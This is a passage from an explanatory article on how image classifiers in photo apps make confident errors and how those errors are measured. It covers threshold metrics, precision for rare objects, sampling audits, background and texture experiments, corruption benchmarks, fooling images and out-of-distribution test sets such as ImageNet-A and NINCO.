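The false-positive rate at 95% recall is measured at a single threshold, where at least 95% of the right labels pass. With only seven right labels, all seven must pass to reach 95% recall, so the threshold has to be 43%. Of the three errors, only the ferret passes, so the false-positive rate is one in three.

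A confidence score can have a high AUROC and still have a substantial false-positive rate. *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018) tested a network trained on house numbers against unrelated photos. The network's ordinary confidence score had an AUROC of 97.4%, but at the threshold that 95% of the house numbers passed, 12.9% of the unrelated photos also passed.

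Like the tests by Pearce and Rashid in the previous section, that experiment compared familiar photos with unfamiliar ones, not right labels with wrong ones. For our ten photos, this version of AUROC is 56%, because a familiar photo scores higher than the ferret or the hamster in 9 of 16 pairs. It also rewards the classifier for keeping the sleeping dog, a familiar animal with the wrong label. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) object that many researchers claim to detect a classifier's errors but test only whether they can detect unfamiliar images.

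### What happens at each threshold

Coverage is the share of photos that keep their label at a given threshold, and selective risk is the share of those labels that are wrong. At a threshold of 90%, five of the ten photos keep their labels and one label is wrong, so coverage is 50% and selective risk is 20%. At 45%, seven photos keep their labels and one is still wrong, so coverage rises to 70% and selective risk falls to 14%. The 90% threshold is worse on both measures because it removes two correct labels but keeps the ferret error.

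The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage at every threshold. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) explains that the area under it is the average selective risk over evenly spaced levels of coverage. For the ten photos, we keep the most confident label, then the top two, and so on up to ten. The selective risks are 0%, 50%, 33%, 25%, 20%, 17%, 14%, 13%, 22% and 30%, and their average is 22.4%. If the three errors had the three lowest scores, the average would be 6.5%. Shin and Kim use the difference, here 15.9 points, as their main measure because it shows how much of the area comes from bad ordering.

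Jaeger and colleagues recommended AURC because it reflects both the number of errors and their order. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024), written by a team that included three of the same researchers, later argued that AURC gives high-confidence errors too much weight. In our example, the ferret accounts for 19.3 of the 22.4 points. The 2024 paper's alternative divides the number of wrong labels that pass by the total number of photos, rather than by the number that keep a label. The ferret then contributes 9 points, the dog 2 and the hamster 1, for a total of 12%.

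That dispute is about comparing methods across all thresholds. A photo app uses thresholds its developers have already chosen, so selective risk at those thresholds most directly measures what its users see.

### Why searches for rare things return so many errors

Suppose 40 of the 20,000 photos in a collection show a bicycle. A bicycle detector finds 90% of those photos (its recall) and wrongly returns 0.5% of the others (its false-positive rate).

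| | Photos | Share returned | Photos returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a bicycle | 40 | 90% | 36 |
| Without a bicycle | 19,960 | 0.5% | about 100 |

The search returns about 136 photos, of which only 26% show a bicycle, a share called the detector's precision. The false-positive rate is low, but it applies to the photos without a bicycle, and there are 499 times as many of those as photos with one. To reach 90% precision with the same recall, the detector could wrongly return only 4 photos, a false-positive rate of 0.02%.

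Neither accuracy nor AUROC reveals the problem. The detector makes about 104 errors in 20,000 photos, so it is 99.5% accurate, but a detector that never returned anything would be 99.8% accurate. AUROC does not depend on how many photos show the object. If 2,000 of the photos showed bicycles, the same detector would have the same AUROC, but it would return 1,800 correct photos and 90 wrong ones, for a precision of 95%. *When Foundation Models Disagree* (2026), a paper on classifying tissue images, reports the area under a precision-recall curve as well as AUROC to check the ordering when one group is much larger than the other.

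A test set with the same number of photos in every category can make a detector look much better than it will be in a family's library, where most categories are rare.

### Checking a collection by hand

The owner of a collection can measure its confident errors without labelling every photo:

1. List every label whose score is above the app's threshold.
2. Pick 200 of them with a random-number generator. The first page of search results won't do, since apps may put their best matches first.
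3. Look at each photo and mark the label right or wrong, using a rule for doubtful cases that was fixed beforehand.
4. Divide the number of wrong labels by 200.

If 30 are wrong, the estimated error rate is 15%. Another random sample would give a slightly different figure, so the result needs an interval. The usual approximation is:

0.15 ± 1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 200) = 0.15 ± 0.05

This gives a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 20%. If we repeated the audit many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. For a collection with 12,000 confident labels, the estimate is 1,800 wrong labels, with an interval from 1,200 to 2,400. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many checks. The formula doesn't work when a sample contains no errors, but in that case the true rate is probably below 1.5%.

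The main weakness of a published test set is that its photos may be unlike the owner's. Sampling from the collection itself avoids this problem. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) likewise checks a random sample of photos from the unlabelled collection to decide which automatic labels to accept.

A label can be nearly always wrong even when the overall error rate is 15%. If "sheep" accounts for 1% of the confident labels, the sample will contain about two "sheep" labels, so estimating how often they are wrong requires a separate sample.

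The audit samples only labels that the app kept, so it cannot count missed photos, such as a photo of a dog that has no label. To find out what share of dog photos a search for "dog" misses, the owner would have to check photos without the "dog" label, which takes a lot of work when the object is rare. In the bicycle example, 4 missed photos are among the about 19,864 that the search did not return. A random sample of 200 of the unreturned photos has about a 4% chance of including any of the 4.

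### Estimating accuracy without labels

Some methods estimate accuracy from the classifier's confidence scores instead of checking photos by hand. The simplest uses the average confidence on the new photos as the estimate, which works only if the classifier is calibrated on those photos.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed average thresholded confidence, which estimates a classifier's accuracy on unlabelled data. Suppose a classifier is right on 80% of a labelled set of test photos. The developer finds the confidence score that 80% of those photos exceed, say 0.72. If 65% of the photos in a new collection score above 0.72, the estimated accuracy there is 65%. The method does not need calibrated scores, but it assumes that the share of photos above the threshold will still match the accuracy in the new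 collection.

Garg and colleagues tested the method on many datasets, using a score based on all the softmax probabilities after temperature scaling, a simple adjustment that improves calibration. On new photos collected for ImageNet's categories, the method's estimates were off by 0.8 percentage points on average, compared with 6.0 for average confidence. It did much worse on photos of subtypes missing from the training set, even though the label set included their broader categories. Across four such datasets, its average error was between 7 and 18 points.

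They also proved that no method of estimating accuracy from unlabelled photos can work for every kind of change. Suppose a new collection has more photos that look like huskies than the training set did. If the owner has a husky, an ambiguous dog is now more likely to be one. If the owner just photographs more husky-like dogs, an ambiguous dog is no more likely to be a husky than before. The unlabelled photos could be identical in both cases while the classifier's accuracy differs, so an estimate has to assume one or the other.

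Developers can also estimate the error rate from how often models disagree. The simplest method is to train two networks on the same data with different random settings and use the share of photos on which they disagree as the estimate. This fails when the networks make the same mistakes. On the four datasets with missing kinds, Garg and colleagues found that these estimates were off by 21 to 30 points on average.

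Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, use agreement more indirectly. They measure how often pairs of networks agree on familiar photos and how often the same pairs agree on new ones. After a mathematical rescaling, the results often fall on a straight line. When they do, each network's accuracy on familiar and new photos falls on nearly the same line, so developers can use the line to estimate a network's accuracy on new photos from its known accuracy on familiar ones. They can check for the line without labels, and its absence gives them some warning that the method may fail.

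On eight datasets where the line fit well, the average error was between 0.3 and 3.9 points. It was about 5 points on wildlife camera photos and images of cancer tissue, where the line fit poorly. The method needs several networks, or several saved stages of one network's training, so an app's developer could use it but an ordinary owner of a photo collection could not.

A further assumption, which *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) makes explicitly, is that the new photos have the same categories as the training set. Our ferret photo violates this assumption because the training set has no ferret category. Average thresholded confidence would count the photo's 98% score towards the classifier's accuracy, and if other networks also labelled it "cat", their agreement would raise the estimate too.

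## Experiments that alter the picture

To look for the causes of a classifier's errors rather than just count them, researchers take pictures whose correct labels they know, change one thing, and see whether the classifier's label changes. They can move a dog to a new background, give a cat an elephant's skin, or blur a sharp photo. If nothing else differs, the edit must have caused any new label, but that could be due to marks left by the editing rather than, for example, the new background.

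### How a field can suggest sheep

Suppose that most of the training pictures labelled "sheep" show a green field and most of those labelled "dog" do not. Training then gives a feature that tracks grass a positive weight for "sheep", much as faces could come to count towards "seat belt". In this invented example, the family dog adds 5 to the logit for "dog" and 1 to the logit for "sheep", while a field adds 6 to "sheep" and nothing to "dog":

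| Photo | "Dog" logit | "Sheep" logit | Label and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on a sofa | 5 | 1 | dog, 98% |
| Same dog in a field | 5 | 7 | sheep, 88% |
| Empty field | 0 | 6 | sheep, 99.8% |

Grass was good evidence in training and would also be good evidence on test photos from the same source, so an ordinary accuracy test would not expose the problem. Grass becomes misleading when the family takes the dog to the countryside. The error looks plausible because sheep are often found in fields. The classifier is most confident on the photo of the empty field, since it contains no dog to raise the other logit.

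### Swapping the background

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) tested how much real networks depend on backgrounds. They sorted part of ImageNet into nine broad categories, such as dog, bird, insect and vehicle. They first trained networks on pictures from which they had removed the object. These networks still labelled 40% to 50% of the test pictures correctly, compared with 11% for random guessing, so the backgrounds alone contain a lot of information about the label.

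To find out whether ordinary networks use that information, Xiao and colleagues cut objects out of their pictures and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In one set, the background came from another picture of the same category, so a dog might move from one lawn to another. In the other, it came from a picture of a randomly chosen category. Both sets contain the marks of cutting and pasting, so the difference in accuracy between them measures the effect of a misleading background. For five networks trained on ImageNet, that difference was 6 to 14 percentage points.

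ResNet-50, a widely used network from 2015, had an accuracy of 96.2% on the original pictures, 82.3% with a background of the right category and 76.3% with a random one. Of the 20-point drop, 14 points appeared even with a background of the right category. Without the first set, a reader might blame misleading backgrounds for the whole drop.

Xiao and colleagues also searched for the worst background for each object. For 87.5% of the objects, they found at least one background that made the network return the background's category instead of the object's. A single insect background could do this to as many as 52% of the non-insect objects. These are worst-case figures, since the backgrounds in personal photos aren't chosen to mislead a classifier.

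More recent networks show the same dependence. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet scenes, filled in the gaps and pasted in objects from up to 918 categories. They used the last-layer weights of ten classifiers to rank each pasted object by how closely its category resembled that of the original object. Across 35 networks, accuracy was about 9 to 19 points lower for the least related objects than for the most closely related ones. The networks included CLIP, so training on text did not remove the effect.

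The scenes with no object in them help to explain why errors are often plausible. On average, six representative networks named the missing object's exact category, out of 1,000, 13.3% of the time. About a quarter of their wrong answers were among the 25 categories most similar to the right one, compared with about 3% when the categories were shuffled. A background can therefore lead a network to a wrong label that is similar to the right one.

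Most of the loss in accuracy came from natural landscapes. In scenes of human surroundings, accuracy more often rose as the object became less related to the scene. Bersch and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that natural scenes look more alike and so create stronger expectations. If so, a misleading field in the background may lower accuracy more than a misleading kitchen.

Bersch and colleagues also examined a vision transformer, a network that divides a picture into patches and combines information from all of them. In some of its errors, evidence from many patches favored the correct object, but the final label was wrong. The correct label was among the top five in 98.7% of these cases, usually in second place. A rule that sometimes swapped the top two labels, based partly on where in the picture the evidence lay, raised accuracy by 5.7 points. They chose the rule's settings on the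 same pictures, so the gain on new pictures could be smaller.

Accuracy counts a wrong label at 30% confidence the same as one at 99%, so these results do not show how many of the errors would pass an app's confidence threshold. The researchers also chose how often each object appeared against each background, so the 14-point drop on random backgrounds would match the drop in a family's library only if the family's photos combined objects and backgrounds in the same way.

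### Shape against texture

A misleading cue can also lie on the object itself. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the surface of another. CNNs are convolutional neural networks, which search for small patterns across the whole picture. The researchers used style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, and they started from pictures that all four of their test networks had labelled correctly. People saw each picture for 0.3 seconds and chose one of 16 categories. The table shows how often each chose the shape, counting only answers that matched either the shape or the texture:

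| | Chose the shape |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

In one example, ResNet-50 labelled an ordinary image of a cat "tabby cat" with 71.1% confidence. When the image showed the same cat with elephant skin, the model labelled it "Indian elephant" with almost as much confidence, 63.9%.

The training pictures were at least partly responsible for the reliance on texture. Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label, and trained another ResNet-50 on the result. Its share of shape answers was 81%. It was also more accurate under most kinds of distortion, though not blur. On ordinary ImageNet pictures its accuracy was 60.2%, compared with 76.1% for the ResNet-50 trained on them.

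Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the conclusion. They object that style transfer spread the texture over the background as well as the object, giving it more space than the shape. They add that the textures contained pieces of shape, such as parts of chairs, and that people answered by clicking on icons that showed outlines. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) also shows examples of textures that contained shape information.

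Burgert and colleagues weakened one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy when they smoothed away texture. It kept 83% when they cut each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces, which breaks up the overall shape. With a 6 by 6 grid, which also breaks up smaller parts such as ears and wheels, it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. On the same 6 by 6 test, a ResNet-50 trained with newer methods kept 62%, and the more recent ConvNeXtV2 kept 65%.

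They conclude that the older network depended mainly on the shapes of small parts. But the comparison with texture is not quite even, because by the researchers' own measures the smoothing they used left about half of the fine texture in place, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. Stronger smoothing might have impaired the network more.

Both experiments are consistent with ResNet-50 making little use of an object's overall shape. Such a network could label a curly rug "poodle" from the curls alone. The newer results are less settled. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that standard networks still relied more on texture than shape and that training with language shifted them towards shape, but it used the same kind of conflicting pictures that Burgert and colleagues criticise.

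### Blur, noise and lighting

Many family photos have the right subject in a familiar place but are blurred, grainy or badly lit. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) studied such problems by applying 15 kinds of digital damage, each at five strengths, to ImageNet's test pictures. They used the resulting dataset, ImageNet-C, to test networks trained only on undamaged pictures.

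For each kind of damage, they added up a network's error rates at the five strengths and divided the total by AlexNet's. The overall score is the average over the 15 kinds. ResNet-50 scored 76.7, which means that it made about 77% as many errors as AlexNet, not that it mislabelled 77% of the pictures. The individual scores show which kinds of damage removed most of its advantage:

| Pictures | ResNet-50's errors as a share of AlexNet's |
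|---|---|
| Undamaged | 55% |
| Changed brightness | 57% |
| Changed contrast | 71% |
| Out of focus | 75% |
| Motion blur | 78% |
| Grain like that of low light | 80% |
| Blur like that of frosted glass | 89% |

ResNet-50 misclassified 23.9% of undamaged pictures, and AlexNet misclassified 43.5%. ResNet-50 kept almost all of this advantage when the brightness changed, but lost most of it when the pictures looked as if they were behind frosted glass.

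Hendrycks and Dietterich also made sequences of nearly identical pictures, for example by sliding a photo sideways one pixel at a time, and found that the labels changed surprisingly often from one picture to the next. A search could likewise find one frame in a burst of phone photos and miss another that is almost the same.

ImageNet-C gives fog the same weight as motion blur, and severe damage the same weight as slight damage. Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness in terms of how often each kind of corruption occurs in the real world, but a simple average does not reflect those frequencies. For example, a household that photographs children indoors at night will have plenty of photos with motion blur and hardly any with fog.

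Damage to a photo may lower a classifier's confidence along with its accuracy. If so, a confidence threshold would remove many of the errors. Shin and Kim's AUROC figures, mostly from digitally degraded photos, suggest that low confidence is a useful warning sign, but some wrong labels still scored higher than correct ones.

### Models from 2025 and 2026

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that the large collections of web pictures now used to train many networks already include blurred, grainy and heavily compressed photos. A network trained on them may do well on ImageNet-C because its training included similar damage, not because it can handle unfamiliar conditions. Either reason is good enough for a photo app when the problem is ordinary blur.

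Li and colleagues invented six artificial distortions to test unfamiliar conditions. One rebuilds a picture as a mosaic of smaller pictures, and another covers it with geometric shapes. They tested 58 vision models and the multimodal language models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and compared them with 19 people. Scores varied widely, but the best models matched or beat the best people. In earlier tests of this kind, people had usually done better than models.

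The design of an image-text model still matters. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a test of 84 CLIP models in which sensitivity to blur depended strongly on the type of image network. Multimodal language models can also turn blur into a plausible mistake. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example from LLaVA, an open model, using an image network trained to resist tampering. With slight blur, LLaVA described a table with a vase of flowers. As the blur increased, the description became a room with a window, then a window with a view of trees, and finally a window with a person's reflection. Each description would suit some photo, and none is worded with any doubt. This single example does not show how often such mistakes happen.

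*VLM-RobustBench* (2026) is broader, testing 11 models from the Qwen, InternVL, Molmo and Gemma families under 133 settings for altering pictures. Its tasks are questions about pictures, some of which require substantial reasoning, so a wrong answer there is not the same as a wrong label in a photo library. The results for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which date from 2024, may not hold for the leading commercial models of 2025 and 2026.

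### Unrecognisable images with high confidence

Other researchers have generated images from scratch instead of altering a photo. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) was the first broad demonstration that a network can assign high confidence to images that people cannot recognise. The researchers' program made random changes to a population of images and kept an image whenever it raised AlexNet's confidence in one of ImageNet's 1,000 labels. One version of the program produced regular patterns, and the other, which changed pixels separately, produced images that looked like television static.

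The best patterned images had a median confidence of 88% across the 1,000 labels, about the same as for natural photos. Static images had a median of 22%, although they reached at least 99% for 45 labels.

Many of the patterned images contained a trace of the object. The image for "starfish" had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the one for "baseball" had red stitching on white. Nguyen and colleagues explain that, to receive a label, an image needs only the features that distinguish that label from the others, not everything a real example would have. The field that leads a classifier to answer "sheep" has the same effect. More broadly, they explain that a classifier divides all possible images among its labels, and the region it assigns to a label can be far larger than the part that real photos occupy. The theorem about ReLU networks describes an extreme case of this.

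A second AlexNet with different random starting weights gave about 64% of the patterned images the same label as the first, so comparing the two networks would have exposed only about a third of the errors. For about 6% of the images, both networks gave the same label with more than 99% confidence.

*SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025) repeated the experiment on newer networks and added a simpler method, which starts with a black image, changes pixels at random and keeps the changes that raise the network's confidence in a chosen label. The final images were still almost all black, with about 1% to 4% of the pixels changed. Median confidence was 96.9% for AlexNet, 98.0% for ResNet-50 and 99.6% for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer from 2020. The transformer also reached high confidence fastest, so a more modern design gave no protection here.

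These results prove that confident errors exist, even on images with almost nothing in them. They don't show that such errors are common, because both research teams searched for them. SPOOF tried 50,000 changes for each label, and its median describes only the images that the search kept. Families don't choose their photos by how a classifier responds, and they are unlikely to photograph a black rectangle with scattered coloured dots.

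### Retraining with a "fooling" label

Nguyen and colleagues added 9,000 of these images to ImageNet as a 1,001st category, trained a new AlexNet on the enlarged set, and ran their search again. The median confidence fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. The same approach failed for a network that classifies handwritten digits. After the first retraining, the search still found many unrecognisable images that the network classified with 99.99% confidence, and repeating the process for 15 rounds did not help. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the patterned images are easier to distinguish from natural photos than from digits.

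Gupta and colleagues also added a "fooling" category, using 10,000 training images for each network. They then allowed SPOOF 150,000 tries per label, three times as many as before:

| Classifier | Median before | Mean before | Median after | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 96.9% | 75.4% | 97.2% | 78.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 98.0% | 79.5% | 99.7% | 82.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | 99.6% | 99.4% | 99.99% | 99.99% |

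For AlexNet and ResNet-50, the means are well below the medians because the search did poorly on a minority of labels. SPOOF had more tries against the retrained networks, so the small increases after retraining do not mean that retraining made the networks worse. Retraining delayed high confidence but did not prevent it. It worked well in one case, lowering ResNet-50's median confidence on images made by the older static-like method from 79.5% to 2.6%.

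Nguyen and colleagues trained a whole new network, while Gupta and colleagues changed only the last layer and left the features as they were. If a nearly black image produces the features of a goldfish, a new last layer has little information to tell the two apart. This may be why the older patterned images still reached a median of 84% on the retrained AlexNet in the later test, compared with 11.7% in the original experiment. Gupta and colleagues' results are good evidence that adding a category to the last layer is not enough to stop SPOOF, but they don't show whether retraining the whole network would.

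## Tests on new photos from outside the training set

Edited pictures, such as a dog pasted into another photo's background, help to isolate a cause, but they are unlike the photos in a family album. Other researchers have collected unedited photos that the networks had not trained on, and checked the labels by hand. The accuracy they report depends heavily on how they chose the photos, and the same network can score very well on one collection and very badly on another.

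### ImageNet's categories, photographed again

For almost a decade, researchers had tuned their networks against the same ImageNet test pictures. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked whether the reported accuracy would hold on new pictures. They repeated the original procedure as closely as they could, taking photos uploaded to Flickr in roughly the same years as the originals and showing them to Mechanical Turk workers in grids of 48. At least ten workers judged each photo. The new test set, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 photos, ten for each category.

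Accuracy fell by roughly 11 to 14 percentage points. The best network went from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet from 56.5% to 44.0%. The newest networks lost slightly less than the older ones. If years of tuning had inflated the old scores, the newest networks should have lost the most, since the most tuning had gone into them. Recht and colleagues conclude that tuning is an unlikely cause, though they cannot rule out that it raised every network's score by a similar amount.

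The choice of photos explained more. For each photo, the researchers knew what share of the workers had accepted it as an example of its category, and they used this share to build three versions of the test set:

| Photos chosen for each category | Average share of workers who accepted them | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ten with shares like those of the original test pictures | 73% | −11.8 points |
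| Ten that at least 70% of workers accepted | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The ten that most workers accepted | 93% | +2.1 points |

All three versions came from the same pool of Flickr photos, and the researchers removed wrongly labelled photos from each. Accuracy still varied by about 14 points between versions, as much as it varied among nearly all the post-AlexNet convolutional networks they tested.

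The size of the main ImageNetV2 drop, shown in the first row, is disputed. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) estimate that the true drop is less than 3.6 points. With only about ten votes per photo, some unclear photos get a high share of votes by luck, so the new set was probably harder than its vote shares suggested.

Family albums can include photos that show little more than a cat's tail, or a birthday cake partly hidden behind someone's elbow, because no panel of workers screens them. Accuracy measured on photos that most workers accepted at a glance is therefore likely to be too high for such a collection. People may also not notice which photos are hard for a classifier. In a similar experiment with CIFAR-10's small images, Recht and colleagues found that people did about as well on the new images that were hardest for networks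 as on the original ones.

### Household objects from unusual angles

Barbu, Mayo and colleagues built *ObjectNet* by having Mechanical Turk workers take new photos of objects such as chairs, teapots and T-shirts with a mobile app. The researchers randomised the background, rotation and viewpoint, so a classifier could no longer rely on teapots usually standing upright in kitchens. The collection has 50,000 photos in 313 categories and is meant only for testing. Networks did 40% to 45% worse on it than on other test sets.

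*ObjectNet* treats each photo as a picture of one object. A reanalysis, *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), questions how much of the drop this explains, and suggests that ObjectNet's scenes contain more objects on average than ImageNet's. If a photo labeled "teapot" also shows a mug, the answer "mug" counts as an error. *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022) reports that the networks' performance improved by 20% to 30% when they were run on the object alone, cut out of its scene.

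Both results matter for photo apps. The larger drop is more relevant to apps that label whole photos, because they have to cope with clutter, but the owner of a photo would not call "mug" a mistake if there was a mug in it. ObjectNet is also harder than most photos taken at home in one respect, because a household's teapot is usually upright in the kitchen.

### Photos selected because a network failed

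*Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) presents ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 photos chosen to be hard to classify. The researchers picked 200 ImageNet categories that are different enough for a mix-up to be a serious mistake, such as calling a Persian cat a candle. They downloaded photos of them from Flickr, the wildlife site iNaturalist and the search engine DuckDuckGo, and ran two versions of ResNet-50 on ten crops of each photo. They discarded a photo if either network labelled any crop correctly or gave the correct label more than 15% confidence. They then limited how often the same mix-up could appear and picked clear photos by hand.

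Ordinary networks are usually at least 90% accurate on ImageNet's own pictures of these 200 categories. On ImageNet-A, a newly trained ResNet-50 was 2.2% accurate. DenseNet-121, which was not used to select the photos, also got 2.2%, and the best vision transformer that Hendrycks and colleagues tested got 28.2%. They estimate that their graduate students would get about 90%. Photos that fool one network also fool others, so the networks must share some weaknesses, and a second classifier of the same generation would be a poor check on the first.

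After looking through tens of thousands of candidates, the researchers described several recurring mistakes. Many involve things that often appear together. The network may label a photo "shovel" because it shows snow, "hummingbird" because it shows a feeder, or "nail" because it shows wood. It also applies some categories too broadly, such as labeling a tricycle as a bicycle. Some errors have no obvious explanation. For photos of a swimming alligator, the labels included "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel".

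An error rate of 98% on ImageNet-A does not mean that a classifier will mislabel 98% of anybody's photos. The researchers' count for dragonflies shows the effect of the selection:

| Stage | Dragonfly photos left |
|---|---|
| Downloaded from iNaturalist | 81,413 |
| After removing those that ResNet-50 could label | 8,925 |
| After limiting repeated mix-ups | 1,452 |
| Chosen by hand | 80 |

Only 11% of the downloaded photos passed the first filter, which kept a photo only if both networks misclassified every crop of it. Because of that rule, 11% isn't ResNet-50's normal error rate either, but it is far closer to what someone with an album of dragonflies might see than the 98% error rate on ImageNet-A. ImageNet-A is useful for comparing networks on hard photos and for finding out what kinds of mistakes they make.

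The scores are also old. In their 2021 paper on CLIP, Radford and colleagues reported that its best version scored 77.1% on ImageNet-A, compared with 2.7% for a ResNet-101 that was equally accurate on ImageNet itself. On ObjectNet, CLIP scored 72.3% and the ResNet-101 scored 32.6%. Training on a much larger and more varied set of web pictures therefore removed much of the trouble that models trained on ImageNet alone had with changed conditions.

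### Photos with no correct label

Hendrycks and colleagues built a companion set called ImageNet-O to test classifiers on unknown categories. They took the larger ImageNet collection, removed all the pictures in the competition's 1,000 categories, and kept those to which a ResNet-50 still gave one of the 1,000 labels with high confidence. They then chose 2,000 clear pictures by hand. For example, ImageNet-O contains a *Tyrannosaurus rex*, which is not one of the 1,000 categories, although "triceratops" is.

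The researchers mixed these unfamiliar pictures with familiar ones, at a ratio of one to five, and tested whether low confidence could pick them out. Random scores would give an area under the precision-recall curve of about 16.7%. Confidence scores gave 16.2% for ResNet-50 and 16.1% for DenseNet-121, no better than random. These networks could easily assign higher confidence to a picture of a *T. rex* than to an ordinary photo of something on their list. The best vision transformer reached 24.8%. Like ImageNet-A, this test deliberately exaggerates the problem, because the researchers kept only unfamiliar pictures on which a network was already confident.

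Test sets for unknown categories also have faulty labels, because some of their pictures show things that do have an ImageNet label. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, checked 400 random pictures from each of the most common sets. They found such things in 20.2% of the pictures from ImageNet-O, 59.5% of those from Places, a set of scenes, and 57.0% of those from Species, a set of plants, animals and fungi. Sometimes the two label sets overlap in meaning, as when a "pickle" is also a "cucumber" or a "hayfield" contains "hay". Other pictures happen to include a known object, such as a plate under a table knife.

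These oversights penalise better networks. One test picture shows a flying fox, which has no ImageNet label, with oranges in the background. A vision transformer recognised the oranges confidently enough to pass the threshold, which counted as an error. ResNet-50 labelled the same picture "squirrel monkey", but with low confidence, which counted as a success. In the Species dataset, more than 85% of the pictures that a strong detection method had supposedly let through by mistake contained known categories.

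Tests on known categories have a related problem, since ImageNet gives each picture one label even if several fit. Vasudevan and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Dough Become a Bagel?*, reviewed the mistakes that some of the best networks still made on ImageNet and judged that nearly half were actually correct. A count of confident errors on such a test will therefore include some correct answers, and these make up a larger share of the count as networks improve.

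### A cleaner test of unknown categories

To avoid these faults, Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), a set of 5,879 photos in 64 categories. They inspected every photo themselves, using a network's top five predictions as a reminder of the thousand known categories, and dropped any photo they were unsure about.

They set each network's threshold so that 95% of familiar photos passed, then measured how many NINCO photos also passed. The table shows the results for ordinary softmax confidence, averaged over the 64 categories. Some networks trained only on the usual 1,000 categories, while others trained first on the full ImageNet collection of about 21,000.

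| Network | Trained on 1,000 categories only | Trained on 21,000 categories first |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B (vision transformer) | 69.5% | 51.9% |
| Swin V2-B (vision transformer) | 69.9% | 51.1% |
| EfficientNetV2-M (convolutional) | 65.3% | 50.7% |
| ConvNeXt-B (convolutional) | 64.7% | 47.2% |

The 47.2% was the lowest figure among 26 networks, and ResNet-50's was 72.4%. The larger training set includes some of NINCO's categories, which might have given those networks an unfair advantage, but Bitterwolf and colleagues found no substantial difference between the categories that overlapped and those that did not.

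A threshold that keeps 95% of familiar photos has to be fairly low. For the vision transformer and the ResNet-50 in the flying fox example, it was 38%, which is higher than the 30% that PhotoPrism sets for "cat". An app with a threshold of 90% would label fewer unknown things, but it would also withhold many more correct labels.

The wrong labels are often ones that a person would accept at a glance. Even with the best detection method that Bitterwolf and colleagues tried, 84% of doughnut photos passed, usually confused with "bagel". So did 73% of chicken quesadilla photos, mostly confused with "burrito", and 69% of spaghetti bolognese photos, mostly confused with "carbonara". Plain black, white or grey frames, such as a phone might take in a pocket, never got enough confidence to pass on the three networks for which the paper gives details.

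For the Galápagos fur seal, the figure was 98%, and networks often confused it with a sea lion. Yet a vision transformer whose label set included "fur seal" gave that label to 92% of the same photos. A network can learn to tell the two animals apart, but a classifier without a fur seal label cannot express that distinction in the labels it assigns.

The CLIP version that did well on ImageNet-A failed to flag at least 67% of NINCO photos as unfamiliar when it chose among the thousand category names without further training. Learning from varied web pictures helped it recognise known things in strange settings, but did much less to lower its confidence when the right name was not on the list.

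Bitterwolf and colleagues did not use the networks' mistakes to select NINCO's photos, but they did look for challenging categories, and they point out that nobody can randomly sample everything a camera might see. The percentages also apply only to photos that show nothing on the label set. If one photo in ten in a collection is like this, a pass rate of 50% means that one photo in twenty gets a wrong label. Researchers still use these collections. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes NINCO and ImageNet-O alongside ImageNet-OOD, a larger collection of 31,807 images in 637 categories that its makers also checked by hand.

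### New breeds under old labels

A family's dog may be a breed that was missing from the training photos, but the correct label is still "dog". Li and Hoiem (2018), in *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples*, studied such cases by leaving part of a category out of training. In one experiment, they trained a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, to tell cats from dogs using 20 dog breeds and 9 cat breeds. They then tested it on new photos of those breeds and on photos of 5 other dog breeds and 3 other cat breeds.

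The error rate rose from 1.6% on familiar breeds to 9.5% on new ones. Li and Hoiem also measured confident errors by counting how many labels with at least 99% confidence were wrong. A calibrated classifier should get fewer than 1% of those labels wrong.

| Task | What was new in the second test | Wrong at 99% confidence or more: familiar | Wrong at 99% confidence or more: new |
|---|---|---|---|
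| Cat or dog | Breeds | 0.4% | 5.3% |
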